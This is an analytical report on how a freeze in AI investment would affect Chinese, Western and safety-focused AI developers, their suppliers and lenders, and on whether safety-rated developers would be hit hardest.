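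An average like this can hide weaknesses. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, did far worse than Claude Opus 5.5 on Amazon's very long coding tasks. By that standard, none of the Chinese developers trains at the frontier, but Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai come close on many tasks. Tencent says its Hy4 model ranked first in November among Chinese models on one test of AI agents.

If an investment freeze stopped the leaders, the followers would probably catch up within months and then have to pay for their own experiments. Z.ai's $216 million was less than 1% of what OpenAI probably spent on research compute in 2026. A small budget is therefore good protection against a freeze only while other developers are still funding experiments.

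### Would a Western crash spare China?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China is better placed than the US to endure an AI crash. American developers would lay off staff, raise prices and rely more on defence contracts. Chinese AI draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and is spread across universities, smaller firms and hedge funds. Its developers also favour cheap open models and practical uses, so they need less money. They could win customers in developing countries while American firms retreated, and those customers would later find it costly to switch.

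One reason given for the risk of a crash was that language models were reaching a plateau, but they kept improving quickly in 2026. Investors can still leave for other reasons, so the claim about China doesn't depend on a plateau.

A bigger difficulty is that Chinese AI has become much more expensive since the article appeared. Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter was more than six times its level a year earlier. By June, a funding boom was creating a new Chinese start-up worth over $1 billion every five days, according to *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026). China could now have its own crash. DeepSeek raised extra money partly in case an AI bubble burst.

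Share prices offer some support for each side. Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell sharply in 2026, but part of the fall had nothing to do with the West, because early investors had become free to sell after the companies listed. At one point on 30 October, an American index of chip companies was down 6%, while an index of leading Chinese companies traded in the US was down 2%. One day is weak evidence, and most companies in the Chinese index also have businesses outside AI.

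China is most exposed in its chip supply. A Western crash would leave many Nvidia chips idle and should make them cheaper, but Chinese developers could buy them only if export rules allowed it. Chatham House expected that the US might tighten those rules after a crash. Chinese-made chips are easing the problem. LatePost reported in August that Z.ai had put more than 50,000 of them into use, and Alibaba plans to release a new chip in early 2027. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, increased its revenue almost nineteenfold in a year, to about $230 million in the third quarter, but Nvidia was already selling more than $50 billion of data-centre chips a quarter in late 2025.

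The evidence on prices is more favourable to Chatham House. In August DeepSeek raised the peak price of its V4-Pro model from $0.87 to $3.96 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while Claude Opus 5 cost $25. DeepSeek earned an 83% gross margin on access to its models even before most of that increase could have affected it, so it could cut prices again if customers became scarce. But Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, which suggests that the best Chinese models may not stay cheap.

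Chinese developers seem less exposed to Western investors than American developers are. But their supply of computing power still depends on US government decisions, and their current budgets depend on a boom in China.

### Whether governments would replace private investors

A strict equity freeze also stops governments from buying shares, but in a real drought, states might buy when nobody else would. China has the clearest means to do so. State investors supplied 2% of DeepSeek's first round and 27% of its second, or about 28 billion yuan. That alone would pay for 18 months of computing at DeepSeek's January-to-July rate.

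However, these investors joined a round that private companies were also eager to join. Most of the state money came from companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, while the national AI fund invested only 1 billion yuan, the same as in the first round. Beijing could tell state companies to keep investing, and would have a strong reason to protect DeepSeek as a national champion. It would have less reason to rescue every specialist, and might prefer to merge the weaker ones.

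European governments would probably move more slowly. When the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, was one of several investors that supplied the rest. EU rules generally let a government buy shares freely only on terms that a private investor would accept, and it is hard to show that the terms qualify when private investors have gone. The EU relaxed its state-aid rules in the crises of 2008 and 2020 and could do so again. Mistral is small enough for France to support alone, but France would find it much harder to pay for a programme on OpenAI's scale.

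Gulf funds have more money and fewer rules to satisfy, but they bargain hard. In 2008, when capital was scarce, investors from Qatar and Abu Dhabi put billions into the British bank Barclays, partly through securities paying 14% interest. OpenAI's autumn round fell short even though investors from the United Arab Emirates were due to lead it. The funds' income depends heavily on oil and gas, so a recession could leave them with less to invest just as developers needed it. The funds would probably rescue a few developers with large businesses, on expensive terms, before supporting a laboratory with no sales.

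### Mistral, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence

Former OpenAI leaders founded the start-ups Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025, and its first product was a service for adapting other developers' models. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Both may since have spent part of that money and raised more.

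With no large business to run, either could last for years on a small team and modest experiments. A laboratory that spent $500 million a year could make $3 billion last six years, but that would cover only about six weeks of OpenAI's research compute at its 2026 rate. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* argued in late 2025 that even the best ideas in this field need billions of dollars of computing, and that the technology giants might buy start-ups that couldn't afford it. A freeze would make such acquisitions more likely, because a laboratory unable to sell shares could still sell itself to a company with cash.

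Mistral has customers and trains general-purpose models, so a fall in demand would hurt it more, but it also has more to offer a government or an industrial partner. None of the three has shown that it can match the leaders' best models. Safe Superintelligence may be pursuing an approach that needs less computing, but outsiders have no results to judge it by.

### The three freezes

The table assumes no government intervenes. The entries for Moonshot, MiniMax and the Western laboratories are the least certain because they are based on old or incomplete accounts.

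| | Equity freeze | Full freeze | Full freeze with falling demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Borrows and keeps building | Pays from profits | Slows building if advertising falls too |
| Tencent | Borrows and keeps building | Cuts computing purchases by up to about 40% | Much the same, because games and advertising pay most bills |
| Alibaba | Borrows more or delays building | Cuts building by about two thirds, or uses savings | Stops most building |
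| DeepSeek | Keeps training and can spend more | The same | The same |
| Z.ai | About 18 months if it raised its $5 billion | The same | Less than 18 months |
| Moonshot and MiniMax | Probably have to shrink | Shrink | Shrink further or merge |
| Mistral | Shrinks or finds a partner | The same | Probably needs state help |
| Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence | Continue with small experiments | The same | The same |

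Alibaba's result in the last column depends on what counts as AI revenue. Its AI products brought in $2.7 billion in the third quarter, and losing 30% of that would cut its $2.3 billion operating cash flow by about a third. If its whole cloud business lost 30% of its revenue and costs stayed the same, the lost revenue would be $2.7 billion, more than its entire operating cash flow. Alibaba would then have to draw on savings even to keep running its existing chips, unless it cut costs elsewhere.

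A fall in demand would barely affect DeepSeek because it has so little revenue to lose. Its annualised revenue had reached about $1 billion by October, so a 30% drop would cost it $300 million a year, and it has more than $20 billion in cash. It has the best chance of the ten developers of increasing its research through all three freezes, if it can get the chips.

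## How one developer's failure to pay would reach the others

The calculations so far treat each developer separately and assume that the others keep paying their bills. That is a big assumption because a few very large customers pay for much of the industry's computing. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (dasTECHNO, *Microsoft Quartalszahlen*, 2026), which is as much as OpenAI's entire revenue for the quarter. If OpenAI alone couldn't pay, Oracle, CoreWeave and their lenders would suffer most, and developers with cash could rent the machines OpenAI gave up. If demand for AI fell everywhere, few companies would want those machines, and the losses could reach suppliers that Anthropic also relies on.

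### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Much of the cash that suppliers invest through compute-for-equity deals later returns to them as payment for chips or computing. A drought wouldn't reverse payments already made or cancel signed promises, but much of the promised money has conditions that a developer in trouble might not meet. The OpenAI terms below come from the companies' announcements and press reports, and the Anthropic terms from its October prospectus, as described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

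| Investor and developer | Paid in 2026 | Still conditional when agreed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia in OpenAI | $30 billion | Nothing known | None known |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion | $35 billion | Reportedly include a stock-market listing |
| AMD in OpenAI | No cash | Up to 160 million AMD shares | OpenAI buys AMD chips, and AMD's share price rises |
| Google in Anthropic | About $10 billion | Up to $20 billion | Revenue targets and certain computing agreements |
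| Amazon in Anthropic | About $5 billion | Up to $15 billion | Delivery of computing capacity |

Under its abandoned $100 billion plan, Nvidia would have invested in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia equipment, so a pause in building would also have stopped the investment. Nvidia invested $30 billion instead, which OpenAI can keep without building anything.

Under AMD's deal, signed in October 2025, OpenAI may buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, in portions that it earns by buying up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last being $600. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. But 6 gigawatts of finished data centres would cost about $228 billion at Epoch AI's figure for a typical site, and OpenAI or its landlords would have to raise that money first. In an equity freeze,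 OpenAI could sell any AMD shares it had already earned, even if nobody would buy its own.

Amazon's $35 billion is the largest sum OpenAI could lose. It would cover about six months of OpenAI's cash shortfall if revenue stays level. If the money depends on a listing, which OpenAI has put off until 2027, a freeze would cost OpenAI both Amazon's investment and the proceeds of the listing.

Anthropic can ask Google for the conditional part of its investment until December 2030. The amount is uncertain. Zinner puts it at up to $20 billion, minus up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the listing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts it at $30 billion, the figure Fortune (2026) gave for Google's April commitment. Google can defer funding if Anthropic misses targets for revenue over the previous twelve months, but the published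 contract omits the targets. Anthropic would probably meet them for a while even if sales stopped growing, because it took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and would take in $68 billion over a year at its third-quarter pace. A 30% fall in demand would reduce that yearly figure to about $48 billion and make Google more likely to defer.

Amazon releases its money to Anthropic $5 billion at a time, as they reach milestones for computing capacity. The arrangement expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so it would outlast a two-year freeze that began in December 2026. But if Amazon slowed construction, both the capacity and the money would arrive late. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic. It can recover them at maturity by keeping money it owes Anthropic under other agreements, so it would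 have a better chance than most creditors of being repaid.

Broadcom may be more useful to Anthropic in a drought than either of them. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later, in place of cash rent for equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.19 billion after two years. Because the contract is already signed, Broadcom should keep accepting the notes even in a full freeze, unless it ran short of money.

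### The company that owns Anthropic's chips

In June 2026 Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone launched a platform to finance chips for AI developers. Apollo (2026) said the platform was designed to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing. The first deal set up the company that buys racks of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom reportedly guarantees $29 billion of it.

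Senior lenders committed $30 billion with Broadcom's support, and junior lenders committed $4.5 billion without it. Epoch AI explains that if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for the racks to be sold. Money from a sale would go to the senior lenders first, and Broadcom would cover any shortfall in what they were owed. The junior lenders would get only what remained after the senior debt had been repaid. The table assumes that the full $34.5 billion is outstanding.

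| Racks sell for, billions of dollars | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 4.5 |

Quartz (2026) reports that Broadcom must cover the senior lenders' full balance, while Epoch AI gives the $29 billion limit. The difference would matter only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion. Losses would be smaller early on, because the company borrows as the racks arrive, and later, because Anthropic's rent gradually repays the debt.

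In effect, the senior lenders have lent to Broadcom, so an Anthropic default would become mainly Broadcom's problem. Broadcom's exposure grew in October, when banks and Blackstone committed to a second deal of the same kind, worth $63 billion, for chips due from 2027. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the company supports an amount equal to the senior part. The announcement doesn't give the size of that part, but if it is the same share as in the first deal, Broadcom has taken on about $55 billion more.

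Adding the $42 billion of rent notes brings Broadcom's possible exposure to about $126 billion, roughly twice its revenue in its 2025 financial year. This is an upper limit, because some of these sums may overlap, and Broadcom would owe all of it only if Anthropic defaulted at the worst moment and the racks were almost worthless. But Broadcom also works on chips for Google and OpenAI, and lenders who doubted its guarantee would charge more for the next deal, whichever developer it was for.

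Google gives similar support at the data centres where these chips will run. At Lake Mariner, for example, it can pay missed rent and take over the lease. Google would then have a finished data centre suited to its own chips, which in a shortage might be worth more to it than the rent.

### How much each supplier depends on one customer

In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion order book, the total customers have contracted to pay in future. The essay *Everyone Survives the Correction, Except the People Who Built It* blames that disclosure for a 12% one-day fall in Microsoft's shares, though the growth of its cloud business also disappointed investors. *Microsoft's $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition* (Scott, 2026) reports that the order book had reached $677 billion by the autumn. If OpenAI signed no large new contract in between, its share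 was about 40%.

| Supplier | Largest AI customer | Customer's contracts, billions of dollars | Order book | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2025 | OpenAI | 281 | 625 | 45% |
| Microsoft, September 2026 | OpenAI | about 270 | 677 | about 40% |
| Oracle | OpenAI | 300 | 638 | up to 47% |
| Alphabet, mostly Google Cloud | Anthropic | at least 121 | 568 | about 21% |
| CoreWeave, September 2025 | OpenAI | 22 | 56 | 40% |

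CoreWeave's figure is old, and the company has since signed other customers, including Anthropic. Amazon sells computing to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Their commitments of $138 billion and $110 billion, if spread evenly, come to about $28 billion a year, or 15% of AWS's current sales.

A supplier's order book exaggerates what it would lose at first if a customer defaulted, because customers usually pay only as the capacity arrives. Sean makes this point about Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Current bills are a better guide to the first months of a default. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was still owed $6.0 billion of it at the end. The $10 billion OpenAI paid in the following quarter was 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft's AI business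 is far less diversified than the company as a whole. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

Anthropic's smaller suppliers are much more exposed than its large ones. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) divided the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to each supplier by that supplier's revenue.

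| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | about 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Nscale, a young cloud company, has promised Anthropic far more computing than it has ever sold. If Anthropic stopped paying, SpaceX could lose more than the $1.25 billion a month in their original lease. Zinner reports that Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can cancel until early 2027.

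Amazon has more to lose as a shareholder than as a supplier. It values its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. If that value halved, Amazon would record a loss of $119 billion, more than a year of its operating profit. It would lose no cash, so it could keep building, but it would have less to sell if it needed money.

### If OpenAI deferred its payments

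Suppose that a full freeze begins and OpenAI, trying to save cash, pays its suppliers only half of what it owes them in 2027.

Microsoft could absorb the loss. At the third-quarter rate, it would lose $5 billion a quarter, reducing its operating cash flow from $58 billion to $53 billion, still more than the $45 billion it spent on equipment. It would probably reassign some of the machines to other customers or to its own model developers.

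Oracle would be in much more trouble. OpenAI's contract averages $60 billion a year, slightly more than Oracle's entire revenue in the financial year to May 2025. The first year's payments should be lower because most of the sites aren't ready, but Oracle is already borrowing to build them. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe interest on its loans and rent to the companies that own many of the buildings. Those companies rely on Oracle's rent to repay their own lenders. CoreWeave has a similar problem on a smaller scale, having borrowed $2.6 billion in 2025 to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI.

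Lenders can't recover money that Oracle has already spent on concrete and chips, but they can refuse to lend for the next site. In a less severe drought, they might only charge more. An extra two percentage points on Anthropic's $63 billion deal would cost about $1.3 billion a year, less than 2% of what Anthropic must pay suppliers in the twelve months to September 2027. A refusal would do far more damage. Junior lenders would probably stop lending first because they have no guarantee, and Broadcom or Google would then have to support a larger share of each deal.

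Suppliers would then have good reason to finish the sites that have power, most of their equipment and a tenant able to pay, and to postpone the rest. Anthropic would therefore receive less of its conditional capacity in the second year, even if it had paid every bill. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom would lose orders and so have less money to invest in developers.

Meanwhile, the machines that OpenAI gave up would return to the market. Halving its planned research in 2027 would free about $23 billion worth of computing a year, more than half of what Anthropic was spending at its third-quarter rate. Most of it would run on Nvidia chips, which almost every developer can use. Rental prices could fall quickly. Supply catching up with demand was enough to cut the price of an hour on an Nvidia H100 from around $8 in 2023 to between $2 and $3 by early 2025.

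Anthropic would gain from lower rents on the capacity it hires at short notice, on which it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter. A 30% lower price would have saved it $1.5 billion and turned its operating loss of $567 million into a profit of about $0.9 billion. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs its models on four kinds of chip and manages them as one pool, so it could use most of the capacity that became available.

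A fall in computing rents would not reduce Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon, which run until 2033 and 2036. If rents stayed low, a rival without long contracts could train and run models more cheaply and charge customers less. Anthropic's prospectus lists being forced to cut prices as a risk, Kahn reports. Mistral and other small Western laboratories have few long contracts and could rent much more computing with the same cash, while export rules would keep many of the machines away from Chinese developers.

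### What would break the chain

The reason for OpenAI's failure matters more than its size. If its customers had moved to Anthropic and Google, those companies would need more computing to serve them and might rent the same machines within months. Suppliers would lose some revenue while they switched customers, but their lenders would have a reason to wait. Late 2026 looked more like this case, because OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing while Microsoft still had more demand for computing than it could meet.

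If customers were spending less on AI altogether, there would be no new tenants. Anthropic would have idle machines of its own, and Google and Amazon would be looking for customers at the same time as Oracle. The chain would continue until suppliers closed sites or lenders accepted losses. Guarantees from Broadcom and Google would protect some lenders by moving the losses to those two companies.

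Even with healthy demand, Oracle might not find new tenants fast enough. OpenAI has contracted for gigawatts of capacity at a few large sites, and only a handful of companies could fill one. Microsoft and Meta rent computing from outside suppliers and could take over part of a site, though in a full freeze Meta would have to cut something else to pay for it.

An Anthropic default would be harder to contain. It is unlikely within two years because the company has so much cash, but it would affect Google, Amazon, Broadcom and SpaceX at once. Many of its machines would also be harder to rent out, because fewer developers have software that runs well on Google's and Amazon's chips than on Nvidia's. Google and Amazon might have to use many of the machines themselves.

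### Help from suppliers

A developer's training plans would be most likely to survive if its supplier agreed to wait for payment, because the developer would keep its staff, models and machines. Microsoft is the supplier most likely to agree to this. It owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and its licence to OpenAI's technology would lose value if OpenAI stopped producing new models. Letting OpenAI defer half of its payments for a year would cost Microsoft about $20 billion, roughly a third of the cash its operations generated in the September quarter alone.

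Oracle and CoreWeave have just as much reason to help, but they can't wait as long for payment because they have to pay their own lenders, who would need to agree to any delay. OpenAI might therefore keep the machines it rents from Microsoft but lose some of the newer ones its roadmap depends on.

A supplier can also take shares instead of cash. An equity freeze as defined here rules that out, but in a real drought a supplier facing a default might prefer shares to nothing. OpenAI would then owe less cash, and it would have another shareholder with a say in what it trained.

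### Takeovers and hiring

A large company could buy the whole business, as SpaceX did with xAI. Grok's development continued under a richer parent, but Musk expects to rent out most of the chips. A buyer such as Microsoft might preserve more of OpenAI's research because it wants frontier models of its own. It would have little reason to pay for two separate training programmes, though, so it would probably merge them and keep parts of each.

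Regulators could object to Microsoft, Google or Amazon buying a leading rival. American competition policy makes an exception for a failing company only if it has no realistic prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy and has looked for a less harmful buyer. OpenAI has over $30 billion in yearly revenue and could probably reorganise, so the exception might not apply. Anthropic would also be difficult to buy because its founders control a majority of the votes on most matters and its strategic partners, according to its prospectus, mostly hold non-voting shares.

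In 2024 three large companies each hired a laboratory's leaders and paid to license its technology instead of buying the whole company. Microsoft paid about $650 million in its deal with Inflection. Amazon hired the founders of Adept and many of its employees. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in its deal with Character.AI, rehired the company's founders and hired some of its researchers.

All three start-ups survived for a time, but none kept its original training plans. Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses, and Character.AI began to rely more on other developers' models. Adept said its original plan would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. The people who left kept working on models but had to start again with a new employer's computing, data and priorities. Suleyman's group at Microsoft, which included much of Inflection's team, didn't preview its first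 large model until August 2025, 17 months after the move.

OpenAI employs thousands of people, so its staff would be harder to absorb and could end up at a different company from its models. Microsoft could keep selling the models under its licence while Google or Meta hired the researchers who knew how to build the next ones.

### The federal backstop dispute

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might provide a "backstop" by guaranteeing some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure. A guarantee would have lowered borrowers' interest rates by making taxpayers responsible for part of the loss if a borrower failed. After widespread criticism, she said that OpenAI wasn't seeking one. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the US had at least five major frontier developers, so others would replace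 one that failed. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres.

OpenAI had, however, asked the White House in October to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. It also proposed grants and loan guarantees for manufacturers of power equipment and other supplies. These measures differ from a rescue because a tax credit makes a data centre cheaper for anyone who can already pay for it, while a guarantee on a developer's own loans is most valuable when that developer fails.

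Sacks's argument is strong if OpenAI fails because customers prefer its rivals, since Anthropic, Google and others could take on its customers and machines. It is weaker in a general freeze, when the developers that might replace OpenAI would also be short of new capacity. In a freeze, the government could guarantee loans for unfinished data centres without saving OpenAI. Like Broadcom's guarantees, this would keep lenders involved and let other developers rent the completed sites, which would help their training plans even if OpenAI's were abandoned.

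The government could also buy shares in a developer. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. An investment of the same size, $8.9 billion, would cover less than two months of OpenAI's shortfall if its revenue stayed level. Officials might find it easier to justify a smaller rescue that kept important services running and stopped a bankrupt developer's models from being sold abroad. Such a rescue would preserve the existing models and perhaps a core staff, but it wouldn't pay for the tens of billions of dollars of research computing needed each year to train their successors on schedule.

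## Whether developers focused on safety would be hit hardest

An investment drought would hurt OpenAI badly but do little harm to Anthropic, which has the best safety ratings of any large developer. The fear that a drought would weaken safety-focused developers and leave the frontier to careless ones therefore applies to OpenAI but not to Anthropic. A likelier danger is that a developer would take fewer precautions in order to survive. Outside researchers might notice, but many depend on donors who hold AI shares, so they could lose funding at the same time.

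### How the argument runs

1. Developers founded around safety have no older business, such as search or advertising, to live on.
2. They therefore need outside capital to train frontier models.
3. A drought cuts off that capital.
4. The frontier passes to companies that care less about safety.

Anthropic's leaders have made most of this argument, though to defend their own decisions rather than to predict a drought. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Amodei told staff that without money from the Middle East, Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The same would be true if careful developers stopped because they ran out of money.

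### Which developers count as safety-focused

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit intended to make advanced AI benefit everyone. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, and Safe Superintelligence has that aim in its name. DeepMind's founders also worried about dangerous AI, and reportedly asked Google for an ethics board when they sold the company in 2014. Judged by founding purpose, then, the safety developers include DeepMind, which is owned by a company whose main business is advertising.

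A company can easily claim to care about safety, so outside ratings are a useful check. The best known are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. A score of 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and anything below 0.7 is an F. "Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of very capable AI. The last two columns come from the calculations for each developer in earlier sections.

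| | Overall score | Existential safety | Training cover | In a full freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | 1.4 | Over four years of cash |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | below 0 | About 18 months of cash if revenue stays level |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | 2.7 | Parent pays from operations |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | 2.2 | Parent pays from operations |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | about −0.6 in 2025 | About 18 months, if it raised its $5 billion |
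| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | not estimated | Cuts building by two thirds or uses savings |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 5.8 | Keeps training, builds less |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.04 | About seven years of cash at its early-2026 rate |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | unknown | Shrinks or finds a partner |

A developer's safety score is a poor predictor of whether it would run out of money. Two of the three best-rated developers and two of the three worst-rated could keep funding their training runs through an investment drought.

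The scores have weaknesses. The graders relied mostly on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. One of the 37 indicators rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and another rewards them for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The overall score also gives every area equal weight, so openness counts as much as plans for controlling dangerous systems. The three leaders are nearly level on those plans, and the panel thought none of them had a credible one.

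Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are safety-focused only compared with other developers. Safe Superintelligence has no rating and has not released a model, so outsiders can judge its focus on safety only by what the company says.

### Testing it on three developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence have no business that predates their AI work, but neither do DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which have published no safety framework. A drought that hurt every AI-only company would remove some careless developers along with careful ones.

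Anthropic did fit the argument until recently. Its projected revenue and costs for 2025, in billions of dollars, gave a training cover of roughly

(4.5 − 2.7 − 2.9) ÷ 4.1 = −0.27

which is not much better than OpenAI's in 2026. If a freeze had begun in December 2025, Anthropic would have had to cut research or find a buyer. Six months later it was paying for its own research compute. Mowshowitz points out that it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, so in five years it had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money. A freeze would still slow its growth.

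OpenAI fits the argument much better, because its sales don't cover even its running costs. It would probably shrink and fall behind.

Safe Superintelligence needs outside money more than either, since it sells nothing. When it launched, its founders said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. That protection would end if the laboratory ran out of cash and had to sell itself to a company with products to release. But it isn't known to be at the frontier, so its failure wouldn't put another developer in the lead.

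If OpenAI fell back, Anthropic and Google would probably take the lead. Their average score is 2.34, compared with 2.32 with OpenAI included, so by these ratings OpenAI's decline would have almost no effect on how careful the leading developers are. The average would drop sharply only if Anthropic failed too. Google and Meta would then be the most likely leaders among the rated developers, with an average of 1.67.

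### Whether the large companies are less careful

Google DeepMind recently extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models, and the use of new models inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also praised DeepMind's rules for securing model weights. But they couldn't tell who at Google, apart from senior executives, could stop a release. They also found Google largely uncooperative on AI regulation, even though DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly expresses concern about risk.

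Meta did worse. Reviewers liked its analysis of possible threats, but it doesn't disclose the danger thresholds that would trigger action, and its framework gives the board no power over releases. Still, it rose from sixth place to fourth in half a year. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Microsoft and Amazon aren't in the index. Both companies published frameworks in February 2025 that cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI, but outsiders have had few of their frontier models to judge.

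A large company has some reasons to be more careful than a specialist AI developer. A disaster could destroy its established business, and it can better afford a delay. Google, for example, would keep earning money from advertising while it fixed a model. But these reasons don't always lead to caution. Meta and xAI's parent, SpaceX, have enough money to pay for it, yet Meta and xAI both have poor safety ratings. Caution also depends on whether the people in charge want it, and at both Meta and SpaceX one founder controls most of the votes.

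So it is unfair to assume that all the large companies are careless. Google is close to OpenAI on most measures. But the argument would hold for a frontier led by xAI, and partly for one led by Meta.

### When a survivor becomes less cautious

Financial pressure can affect Anthropic's decisions even if the company never runs out of money. Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. That need will grow as larger payments fall due towards 2030, and it gives managers a reason to release models sooner and turn away fewer customers.

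Several parts of Anthropic's structure should have the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic warns that shareholders may have difficulty replacing its directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

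These arrangements protect managers from impatient shareholders but not from suppliers, who can demand payment whatever the trustees think. The public benefit duty is also hard to enforce, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue over it, not the people it is supposed to protect. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a sensible body for governing a company, but not one designed for AI safety.

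Much therefore depends on what the founders believe, and they don't believe in slowing down alone. In June 2026 Anthropic warned in a report that AI might design and train its own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) says the company asked the major laboratories to slow or pause, days after it had reportedly filed in secret to sell shares. OpenAI made a similar call, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. All three would stop only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped too and could prove it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for others to do the same, but it wants everything else to apply to the whole industry.

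The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that a company never has to keep a pledge of this kind, because at least one rival will always refuse. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has defended the company's position by arguing that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. Both points can be true. A lone pause might achieve little, and a company that needs revenue has an obvious interest in believing so.

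Anthropic removed its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, as the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes. This timing suggests that a shortage of money wasn't the cause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their promises to pause while money was easy to get. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything to replace it. Competition weakened these commitments during a boom. A drought that slowed every rival might relieve some of that pressure, but Google would still be competing.

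Anthropic has sometimes accepted a loss for its principles. Early in 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and gave up a contract worth up to $200 million. That was just over 1% of its revenue in the first half of the year, so it could easily afford the loss. Removing the customers who break its usage rules would cost about $2 billion over nine months, which would be a harder choice in a slump.

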